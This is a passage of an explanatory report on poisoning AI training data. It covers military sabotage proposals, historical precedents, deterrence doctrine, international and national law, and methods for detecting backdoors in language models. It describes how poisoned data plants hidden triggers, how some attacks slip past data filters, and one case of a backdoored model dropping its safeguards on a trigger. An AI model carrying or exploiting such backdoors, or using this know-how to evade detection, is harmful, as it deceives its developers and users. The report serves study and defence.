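China and Russia increasingly use AI for reconnaissance and targeting, but poisoning would not affect every military use. Grossman and Goldman describe Ukrainian drones that a human flies towards the target before handing over to a model that follows a patch of pixels in the camera image. Teaching that model to mistake tanks for lorries would achieve little, because the operator has already chosen the target. The United States also depends on AI, and Conti calls it particularly vulnerable because its armed forces use open-source, commercial and foreign data. It could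 therefore lose more than it gained if everyone took up poisoning. Conti says rivals are already developing such attacks, but gives no example.

Conti thinks an engineer inside the rival's programme would offer the best chance of success, though at the highest risk. To show that recruitment is feasible, Conti cites a finding from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* that over 90% of Chinese AI PhD students who come to the United States stay after graduating. This is a reason to doubt that recruitment is feasible, because a graduate who stays in California can't tamper with a dataset in a Chinese military laboratory. An intelligence service would need one of the few who go home, and Chinese security officers presumably watch those people closely. An agent in such a laboratory could also report on what it is building, and the service might not want to risk that source on sabotage that may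 not work.

Conti would confine the effects by poisoning only military systems, such as a model that recognises vehicles, and by using triggers that occur only in specific military situations. This limits which system fails and when, but not what it does when it fails. A drone that no longer recognises an American armoured vehicle might ignore it or attack a bus instead. Conti accepts that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on software that makes recommendations to commanders, warns that misidentified targets and unintended escalation are possible even when a human formally makes the decision.

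Conti calls poisoning by a human agent nearly impossible to attribute. That may be true of a few altered files, but an engineer who gets caught can confess. Conti also expects that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States, especially after finding signs of interference. Because American officers now publicly argue for poisoning, a government could plausibly blame poisoning for its own software's mistakes, even with little proof.

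Finally, Conti claims that commanders who distrust their targeting software may return to slower human methods, so poisoning helps the attacker even if it does little direct damage. But this benefit depends on commanders learning at least something about the poisoning. A rumour might therefore create as much doubt as a real attack and cost much less. Doubt could even help the rival if its officers had been trusting the software too much.

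Conti's strongest argument is that a rival that suspects poisoning may have to check a huge amount of data, most of it clean. Hershkovitz agrees that attackers can often cause harm cheaply, while defenders spend heavily to find the problem, verify it and restore the system. But that applies mainly to planting text on the open web, since recruiting an engineer in a military laboratory isn't cheap.

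### Farewell, Merlin and Stuxnet

The United States has secretly sabotaged rivals' technology before. In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a directorate to collect the results of Western research (Oleson, 2024). French intelligence recruited a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, in 1981 and code-named him Farewell. Vetrov supplied 4,000 KGB documents about the collection effort, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996).

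Weiss, who worked for the US National Security Council, suggested using the KGB's shopping list against it. A 2004 column in the Taipei Times, based on a memoir by the former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, describes computer chips designed to pass Soviet quality tests and fail later. The Americans also passed on flawed designs for stealth technology and space defence, and Soviet scientists lost time and money on them.

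Reed's most famous claim is that malicious code caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The KGB had sent an agent into a Canadian company to steal control software, and the Americans, alerted by Vetrov's documents, had hidden the code in it. A former KGB officer from the region said that the only explosion there that year was minor and resulted from poor construction. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. Participants have therefore documented the general scheme, but only Reed's account supports the enormous explosion.

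In the Farewell operation, the Americans knew what the KGB wanted and the KGB came to collect it, an advantage that someone posting false text on the web lacks. The closest equivalents in AI are giving misleading answers to a company that is secretly distilling a model, or leaving a false dataset where a hacker will steal it.

Operation Merlin shows how sabotage can help its target. In 2000 the CIA had a former Russian weapons engineer leave deliberately flawed plans for part of a nuclear bomb at an Iranian mission in Vienna, in order to waste Iran's time. In 2006 the journalist James Risen reported that the engineer had noticed a problem and hinted at it in a letter to the Iranians, who could then have fixed the problem and used the rest of the plans. Prosecutors disputed Risen's account at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the operation.

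Whoever is right about the letter, plans meant to fool a nuclear scientist have to be mostly correct. A poisoned dataset has the same drawback, because a laboratory that bought years of good data from a front company would keep the benefit even if the one poisoned batch failed.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially admitted it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching uranium. Stuxnet also spread to computers far from Natanz, which helped outsiders find it, and anyone who obtained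 a copy could study how it worked.

Stuxnet's designers could roughly estimate the damage it did because international inspectors regularly published counts of Iran's centrifuges. Nobody publishes comparable data on a military's AI models, so an agency that poisoned one might not find out whether the poisoning had worked until a war.

### Why data is hard to aim

An attack through poisoned data succeeds only if five things happen. The poisoned material has to get into the training set, the model has to learn the intended behaviour, and later training must not remove it. The rival must still be using that model when a conflict starts, and the trigger then has to appear in the field. If these were independent and each had a 50% chance, the attack would work about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance for each, it would work about a third of the time.

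An intelligence service could improve its odds by making many attempts, and a failure does little harm if nobody notices. But an army could hardly rely on poisoning to stop enemy drones from recognising its vehicles. Conti suggests combining poisoning with camouflage and decoys, which makes sense because these would help even if the poisoning failed.

Military technology can also change faster than poison takes effect. According to Grossman and Goldman, Ukraine used AI tracking in 2024 to get around Russian jamming of its drones' radio links. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. If poisoned text takes months to reach a new model, and an army takes months more to deploy it, the system may no longer matter much by the time it is poisoned.

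Retraining a model gives false documents that are still online another chance to influence it, but the developer may also drop the source, add better data or change its methods, and the attacker would have no way of knowing. Hershkovitz points out that an attacker can plant a dormant behaviour long before a crisis. However, the behaviour has to survive more of these changes if the wait is longer.

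A trigger also raises practical problems. A backdoor can pass ordinary tests, but a Chinese army buying a vehicle classifier would probably test it on pictures of American tanks, and would notice if it missed them all. The attacker could instead train it to miss only tanks painted with a particular pattern. American crews would then have to paint the pattern on their tanks, where Chinese satellites and drones could photograph it. If analysts labelled those photographs correctly and added them to the training data, they might remove the backdoor without knowing about it.

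The attacker might also be sabotaging a project that was going to fail anyway. Grossman and Goldman list several ordinary reasons machine learning projects fail, such as poor data and models that are never used outside the laboratory. An agency that saw a rival's project fail might wrongly credit its own operation and put more money into a method that doesn't work.

### An image classifier and a frontier language model

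These difficulties affect different models to different degrees:

| | Military image classifier | Frontier language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual way in | An insider or a supplier | The open web, suppliers or insiders |
| Other users | Few | Many companies, governments and private people |
| Can the attacker check the result? | Rarely before combat | Often, by asking the public version questions |
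| Likely effect of success | Errors about particular objects | Anything from biased answers to harmful code |

Language models are easier to reach, but the effects of poisoning one are harder to confine. An attacker can also check whether the poisoning worked, especially if the developer publishes the model, as many Chinese developers do. But a military may privately train the model further, and the attacker can't query that version.

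Grossman and Goldman argue that a "good enough" model in the right place is more useful in war than the most advanced one. They expect smaller, specialised models to do much of the military work. If they are right, many of the models most worth poisoning will depend on specialised data that outsiders can do little to influence through the web.

### Harm to allies, civilians and the attacker

A rival's military may use an AI model that civilians elsewhere also use. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, according to Bresnick and Probasco. If an American agency poisoned such a model's training data to stop this, it would also poison a product that businesses, hospitals and allied governments might use.

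American and Chinese developers both collect text from the web, so false documents meant for a Chinese model could also reach an American one. The US military is a large customer for commercial AI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that began with Google's Gemini model, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told all personnel to start using it in their work. An American agency that planted false documents could warn American developers to filter them out, but each warning would increase the risk of a leak. If it didn't warn them, American officers might rely on its false information.

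Human checking may not catch the error either. Hershkovitz observes that analysts and AI models both learn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and other shared sources. An analyst who doubts a model's answer and looks it up may find the same planted claim. This would make poisoning more effective against a rival, but it could also mislead the attacker's own analysts, who read Wikipedia too.

Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data as a military strategy could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. Armed forces rely on maps, weather reports and shipping records that civilians also use, so a state that falsified shipping records to confuse a rival's logistics software could also mislead ports, insurers and relief agencies. If people learned that governments were doing this, they would have reason to doubt accurate records as well.

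Conti concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but thinks protecting national security and American troops justifies the risk. That trade-off looks worse for the United States than for most countries, because its companies sell AI worldwide. Foreign customers might reasonably wonder whether an American agency that corrupts Chinese models would also corrupt the American ones they buy.

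### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

Conti wants to use poisoning to gain an advantage in a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead see sabotage as a way to discourage states from racing to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect any great power to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first if it can. Rivals would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and the threat would make them more cautious. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

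Under MAIM, a state would start with limited, covert sabotage, which could include tampering with training data. If the rival continued, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in stages gives the rival chances to back down. Hendrycks has suggested that a state should act when a rival sets thousands of AI systems to work on AI research without human involvement.

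MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both countries down but never stopped either. The threat of a delay would do little to deter a government that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world.

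Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, its origin is usually clear, and the victim can almost certainly retaliate. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, and sabotage may fail. A threat of sabotage may also be too dangerous to carry out. The paper notes that under a 2018 policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

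Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM works more like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A state would act before the rival finished its project, so the threat does not depend on retaliation or on the rival knowing who carried out the sabotage. They also quote RAND Corporation researchers, who object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carried on would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research.

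Sabotage can be useful without being certain to succeed, but this is a better argument for attacking data centres than for poisoning data. *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Ukrainian attacks on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Yandex said that one of them shut down after a drone attack. Both governments could see what had happened, and Russia now has a concrete reason to expect more attacks.

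### Whether a secret threat can deter

Hendrycks and colleagues want states' readiness to sabotage one another to be common knowledge, so that nobody misjudges the danger. Poisoning, however, works best when the target knows nothing about it. A state can partly reconcile these aims by announcing a capability and hiding the details, as navies do when they disclose that they have missile submarines but not where they are. But a navy can also prove its capability by testing a missile in public. To prove that it had poisoned a rival's data, a state would have to reveal some of the poison, and the rival could then remove it and look for more of the same kind.

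Even apart from secrecy, poisoning is hard to use for deterrence, which requires a state to delay or stop its rival's project. Poison that makes a model generally worse will slow the project down, but the developers can see the damage and go back to an earlier version. They won't see a well-made backdoor, but it won't slow the project while it stays hidden.

A state could get around this by waiting until the rival had finished training and then announcing the backdoor. The rival would have to use a model it couldn't trust, search it for the backdoor, or train a new one, which might take months. Even a false announcement might work, at least once. But a government that feared losing the race might use the model anyway. Conti expects militaries to do this with corrupted systems that are still destructive enough to be useful.

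Planting a backdoor in a very powerful AI could also make it more dangerous to everyone. Because training on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, a saboteur who meant to add one hidden weakness might make the whole system harder to control. Preventing a loss of control is one of the main reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for deterring projects to build such systems.

### If the rival finds the poison

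Conti proposes planting the poison in peacetime, to prepare for a possible war. A Chinese officer who found a backdoor in a targeting system during a crisis over Taiwan would not know whether the Americans had put it there years earlier as a precaution or were about to attack. The officer might also suspect every other system trained on similar data, and advise using weapons before they failed.

An undetected backdoor could cause a different kind of accident. Conti lists a greater risk of "operational miscalculation" by the enemy as a benefit of poisoning. That might be true in a war against a weak opponent, but the risk is much less attractive against China or Russia. Their commanders have nuclear weapons and could escalate because a corrupted model had misread an ordinary troop movement. The few Americans who knew about the backdoor might guess the cause, but they couldn't warn the other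 side without admitting to the sabotage.

A state also couldn't easily undo the poisoning, because it can't recall the data from archives and models that other people have already copied. An army can at least switch off a radio jammer when a ceasefire begins.

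## What does the law say about stealing and poisoning data?

Stealing a foreign laboratory's data or secretly corrupting it is usually a crime in the laboratory's own country. International law, which governs how states may treat one another, is much more permissive. No treaty deals specifically with data poisoning, so lawyers have to apply older rules about war, spying and interference, and they disagree about some of the results.

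### Spying and sabotage in peacetime

Almost every government spies, and few have argued that spying as such violates international law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 study, is the nearest thing to a standard reference. In it, a group of experts set out how they thought existing law applies to cyber operations. According to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, published by CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated centre that sponsored the manual, the experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that the method may be. For example, hackers who crashed a hospital's network while copying its records couldn't excuse the crash by calling it espionage. A minority of the experts would have given spies more latitude.

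Several scholars whom CCDCOE cites think general international law treats stealing commercial secrets no differently from other spying. States don't agree on whether world trade rules protect a company's secrets from a foreign government. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither country would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies, but that was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

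Sabotage raises more legal questions than theft because it changes something in another country. The owner of a stolen dataset can still use it, but may not be able to if the data has been poisoned. Whether the sabotage is lawful depends mostly on its effects, or on the effects the saboteur intended.

### Corn and Jensen's argument

*"Attacking" Big Data*, by the American law professors Corn and Jensen (2023), examines whether the United States could lawfully poison the data China uses to develop AI. They think it often could, but say in a summary, Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, that they are not advocating it.

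The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think poisoning is unlikely to count as force, since most cyber operations fall below that threshold even when they are disruptive. They accept that sabotage can cross it. Many lawyers think Stuxnet did, because it broke machines, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

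If poisoning is not even a use of force, a country that discovers it has no right to respond with armed force. A scholar interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War* favors an explicit norm against armed responses to attacks on data that do not directly injure people or damage property.

The next rule forbids a state from intervening in another's affairs. A state breaks it by coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen argue that corrupting data is not automatically coercive, but may be if the aim is to control what China does or to take away a choice that is legally China's. They would judge each operation separately, considering where the data came from and how much it mattered to China's AI development.

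Finally, they find no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such, so they would consider an operation lawful if it is neither forceful nor coercive.

They mention a long history of sabotage, including Germany's destruction of two million tons of war materials in New York harbour in 1916. But that history shows only that states commit sabotage. Unwritten international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. A government that denies its sabotage leaves little evidence of such a belief.

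Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack, and in most cases isn't a prohibited intervention either. So if the poisoning is illegal, the United States couldn't defend it as self-defence, or usually as a countermeasure, which is a normally illegal act that the law permits in response to another state's illegal act. Their case therefore depends heavily on the poisoning breaking no rule, and many governments think it could break another rule.

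### Is sovereignty a rule?

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive right to exercise the functions of a state in its own territory. Governments agree that it is a basic principle of international law, but not on whether a cyber operation that involves no force or coercion can violate it.

Norway said in 2021, in a position reproduced by CCDCOE, that sovereignty is a rule in its own right. Brazil and Canada have said much the same. The United Kingdom takes the opposite view, and the US Defense Department's top lawyer said in 2020 that states' practice was too inconsistent to establish a general ban on such operations. Israel has called the question unclear. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) sorts these views into "only a principle" and "not only a principle", alongside a model that treats sovereignty as international authority.

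Treating sovereignty as a rule doesn't settle whether poisoning data breaks it. Norway would consider the type of operation, the scale of the intrusion and its consequences. Only 37 governments, under a fifth of the UN's members, have published positions on international law in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

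UN talks have not resolved the disagreement. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes one group of states, including Japan, Australia and the EU countries, that wants to apply existing law, and another, including Russia, China and Iran, that wants new binding rules. A permanent UN forum on cybersecurity held its first full session in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records a request there to avoid duplicating other UN talks about AI. Data poisoning is both a cybersecurity issue and an AI issue, so it could easily be neglected in both sets of talks.

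UN members have agreed on 11 voluntary norms, one of which fits backdoors well. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". A government that sold a laboratory a dataset containing a backdoor would violate the spirit of this norm, and probably its wording. But the norm concerns the security of information technology products, and states have not said whether a dataset is one. In the same report, states also called for protecting data used to train AI models. Neither the norm nor this call is binding, and the norms don't forbid anything that international law otherwise allows.

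### Three cases in peacetime

Applied to three possible operations, the rules probably give these answers:

| | Copying a private dataset | Corrupting a military classifier | Putting false text on one's own websites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of force | No | Probably not, unless deaths are foreseeable | No |
| Prohibited intervention | No | Disputed | Rarely |
| Breach of sovereignty, if that is a rule | Disputed | Probably | Probably not |
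| Crime where the target is | Usually | Yes | Often not |

Copying a dataset is the easiest case, at least if the hackers leave the original intact. When a company does the copying, its government is legally responsible only if the company acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. The US agencies found that Chinese distillers acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but awareness alone would not meet that test. Under a separate UN norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, but training on a rival's model outputs is probably not such an act.

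Suppose instead that an American agency pays an engineer to make a Chinese vehicle classifier miss American tanks. China's defence is clearly its own affair, but the operation may not be coercive, because a backdoor that Chinese leaders don't know about doesn't push them towards any decision. However, Australia's published position is that depriving a state of control over inherently sovereign matters is coercion, and a government whose weapons secretly don't work has arguably lost some control over its defence. Announcing a backdoor to make China abandon an AI project would be much more clearly coercive, so poisoning as a deterrent is legally riskier than poisoning for the secret wartime advantage Conti wants.

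Whether poisoning counts as a use of force also depends on the classifier's errors. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, argues in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026) that a state does not use force merely by taking non-forceful steps to stop a rival's AI-enabled weapons from being used against it, if no other country suffers. Poisoning data so that a drone overlooks a tank fits that description. The argument that the poisoning was a use of force would be much stronger if the poisoner could foresee that the drone would hit a bus instead, even if that happened years later. No state is known to have taken a public position on such a case.

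When an intelligence service publishes false articles on its own websites, the developer's crawler fetches the pages and the developer decides whether to train on them. The service doesn't enter anyone's computer, so this is hard to call an intrusion. False claims about a radar component don't coerce anyone either, though false voting dates meant to keep people from the polls might. In the UN report, states expressed concern about covert information campaigns against other states, but that doesn't create a rule against false web pages.

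### After fighting starts

The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict exists. Samuel White, a legal scholar, points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that most poisoning would take place before then, and that later harm doesn't bring the earlier act under that law. White proposes filling this gap with the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that preserves basic principles of humanity in situations that treaties don't cover, but concedes that most lawyers think the clause also applies only in armed conflict.

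During a war, the rule of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both rules are settled, but how they apply to poisoning depends largely on whether it is an "attack", which the treaties define as an act of violence.

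The Tallinn experts counted cyber operations as attacks if they were reasonably expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, explains in *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) that most of the experts would also count a loss of function as damage if repairing it meant replacing physical parts. A poisoned model can be retrained without replacing any chips, so spoiling its performance would not count as an attack, but poisoning it would if the attacker expected this to make a drone kill people.

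Someone who poisons an enemy's training data may be responsible for what the enemy's weapon then does. In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik imagines an army that gives villagers toy turtles with a pattern that makes the enemy's automatic guns mistake the toys for rifles. Researchers have made such a turtle, though it fools a model that has already been trained and doesn't poison its data. Kwik argues that if the army wanted the villagers dead, handing out the turtles was itself an unlawful attack. The same reasoning should apply to poisoned data. This is one scholar's attempt to settle the question, and his test depends on what the saboteur knew and intended. Its answer is less certain when poisoned software only advises a human, who then decides to shoot.

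How well the law protects civilian datasets depends on whether data is an "object". The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, and *Bombing Clouds* (ICT4Peace, 2026) explains that a data centre is plainly an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought the data inside was not an object, because it is intangible, although they agreed that data essential to medical units has its own protection. On that view, an army could corrupt a civilian weather dataset without attacking a civilian object, and the lost data would not itself count in the proportionality calculation.

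Military and academic lawyers debated this at a workshop in November 2025, described in Klaudia Klonowska's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Articles of War, 2026). Some experts distinguish "content data", which would include training data, from the "process data" that makes up a model. Others would protect only essential data. But a dataset can be essential one year and obsolete the next, so soldiers might not know whether it is protected.

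### American law

US law also treats spying and sabotage differently. The covert-action statute covers secret government efforts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, but not activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The CIA could therefore steal a Chinese dataset without following the covert-action procedure, but would have to follow that procedure to poison one.

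The president must first find in writing that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies taking part and can't approve something they have already done. In an emergency, the president can put the finding in writing up to 48 hours later. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

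Conti's Lieber Institute article places data poisoning within this system, with the military supporting an intelligence agency. But if the military runs the operation itself, it may not need a finding. The statute exempts traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress decided that these include several broad kinds of secret military cyber operations. The Pentagon must report the sensitive ones to Congress within 48 hours after they take place.

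Under the US covert-action law, a presidential finding can't authorise a violation of the Constitution or a US statute, but the law sets no such limit for international law. The law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. False web pages aimed at a Chinese model could end up in an American model's training data, but because the ban depends on intent, an agency could argue that an accidental effect on Americans was lawful.

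The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 applies to people who steal from American companies. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that:

- the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and that it was valuable because others didn't have it;
- the defendant knowingly took, copied, altered, received or otherwise misused it without permission;
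- the defendant intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent it controls.

Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years and doesn't require a link to a foreign government, which is why Linwei Ding's theft convictions stood when the judge threw out the espionage counts.

A private training set can qualify as a trade secret. In the Equifax case, prosecutors treated the company's data compilations and database designs as trade secrets. Publicly available text would not qualify, but a laboratory's rules for selecting it could. The act also covers altering a trade secret, so prosecutors might be able to use it against a foreign agent who poisoned a private dataset.

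### Chinese law

China's laws on taking data are broader and vaguer. Its Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data "related to national security and interests", but doesn't define that phrase. A foreign company that buys specialised Chinese data may therefore not know whether it has broken the law. The law also covers cyberattacks by spy organisations on government bodies and critical infrastructure, which could include poisoning their data. The authorities can detain a person for up to 15 days for an act of espionage too minor to be a crime.

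China's Data Security Law of 2021 is more directly relevant to poisoning. It has the authorities classify data partly by how much harm would result if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or stole it. It also allows China to pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms its national security.

China's closest equivalent to the Economic Espionage Act is a criminal offence added in 2021, which covers stealing, buying or illegally supplying trade secrets for any foreign organisation or person. Prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government would benefit. A Chinese engineer who copied an employer's AI secrets for an American start-up could therefore be convicted without any link to the US government. American prosecutors, by contrast, needed a link to the Chinese government to convict Ding of economic espionage.

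## Can poisoning be detected, removed and traced?

Developers can often catch crude poison and simple backdoors, but no test can show that a large model is free of them. Developers can screen the data before training, monitor the training, test the finished model or inspect its internals. If they find something, they still have to remove the unwanted behaviour and trace its source.

### Screening data before training

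A screen is software that checks each item and flags the suspicious ones. It might look for unusual words, compare the item with data the developer trusts, or have a language model read it. A screen works only if the poison differs from ordinary data in a way the software can detect.

Because poisoned documents are so rare, even an accurate screen flags mostly clean ones. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A screen that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones.

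| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the collection | 250 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged | 248 | About 1 million |
| Missed or passed | 2 | About 999 million |

The screen flags about 4,000 clean documents for every poisoned one. A reviewer checking one a minute during working hours would need about eight years to get through everything flagged, so the developer can't realistically use the screen to find out whether anyone has attacked. Deleting everything flagged may still stop the attack. The developer would lose 0.1% of its text and keep two or three poisoned documents. In the experiment where 250 documents planted a backdoor, 100 were too few. An attacker would need to start with about 25,000 poisoned documents to have 250 left after this screen.

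The 99% is the doubtful part of this example, because a developer can measure a screen only against attacks it knows about. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters, one that looks for words with unusual frequencies and one that uses a language model to read the examples. Both caught every example of an older attack that inserted the odd word "BadMagick". Against Phantom Transfer, the researchers' own attack using ordinary-looking short answers, neither filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the language model how the attack worked and what it promoted. The filters flagged a similar share of clean data, so they were hardly better than guessing.

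Filters can also miss more ordinary kinds of poison. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset and set several filters to flag the most unusual 2%. Most versions flagged none of the poisoned examples, although a random 2% of all the examples would have included about two.

The filters that developers already use on web pages don't help much either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 5.5% of pages with a planted comment survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The researchers suggest comparing successive copies of a page so that developers can treat newly added comments with more suspicion than the article above them.

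A more promising method looks for patterns across many examples. Poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction to have an effect, so they tend to have something in common. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that uses this idea and works without an estimate of how much poison there is. The filter suppressed a range of attacks across 19 set-ups. But it also removes good examples from collections that contain no poison, and an attacker who knew how it worked might be able to evade it.

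Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in an agent through pretraining, argue that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document. Their poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change. A screen that caught 99% of the roughly half a million documents would leave about 5,000, and in one run the backdoor still worked a few times with about 2,500. The screen would therefore have greatly weakened the backdoor but not fully removed it.

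### Watching training

A developer that controls training can also look for examples that affect the model in unusual ways. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that select reliable examples or limit the influence of bad ones during training. These methods depend on the model responding differently to poison than to clean data, for instance by learning a crude trigger unusually fast. The studies the paper cites for these methods date from 2019 to 2022, before the current generation of language models.

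The figures that developers normally watch are little help. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Testing for a suspected backdoor partway through training could also be falsely reassuring. The backdoor in the largest agent studied was much weaker right after pretraining than after post-training had taught the agent to hold a conversation.

### Testing the finished model

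Ordinary tests miss a well-made backdoor because they don't contain its trigger, so a tester has to search for the trigger. To find out how well such searches work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has never seen the training data.

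A simple method did best. The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

A real tester could not expect to do as well, because the list already contained the trigger. Trying every token in a model's vocabulary is feasible, but there are more than a billion possible two-token triggers, and nobody can list every situation that might serve as a trigger. The researchers also tried methods that start with arbitrary text and adjust it step by step to provoke the behaviour. These methods never found the planted trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

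Triggers are often less precise than the attacker intended, which makes them easier for testers to find. One model had learned to drop its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama had the same effect up to 97% of the time.

An auditor can also question the model directly. Draganov and colleagues poisoned a model to favour Ronald Reagan, then asked it about its favourite things. A second model flagged the poisoned model as suspicious in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Questioning worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

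### Scanners for language models

A scanner tries to find a backdoor without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. The best-documented recent one comes from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the hidden marker that normally comes before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
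2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. With a real one, the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and unlike its normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

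The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These results are good, but 13 models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a public repository. If the repository scanned 100,000 models and ten had backdoors, nearly all of the thousand or so flagged models would be clean.

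The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters and backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner is not a "silver bullet", works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and needs the model's files. Outsiders therefore can't scan a model that a company offers only over the internet, though the company could.

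Part of Microsoft's scanning method did badly in another group's test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, which prompts the model differently. Still, the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic and a tone leaks less than a fixed phrase.

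An earlier scanner, BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a memorised output strongly predicting the next. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own models, it found 43% to 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and did worse than its creators had reported. Microsoft's team had an interest in its own scanner doing better, but the result is a good reason to test any scanner on models that its designers didn't make.

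### Looking inside the model

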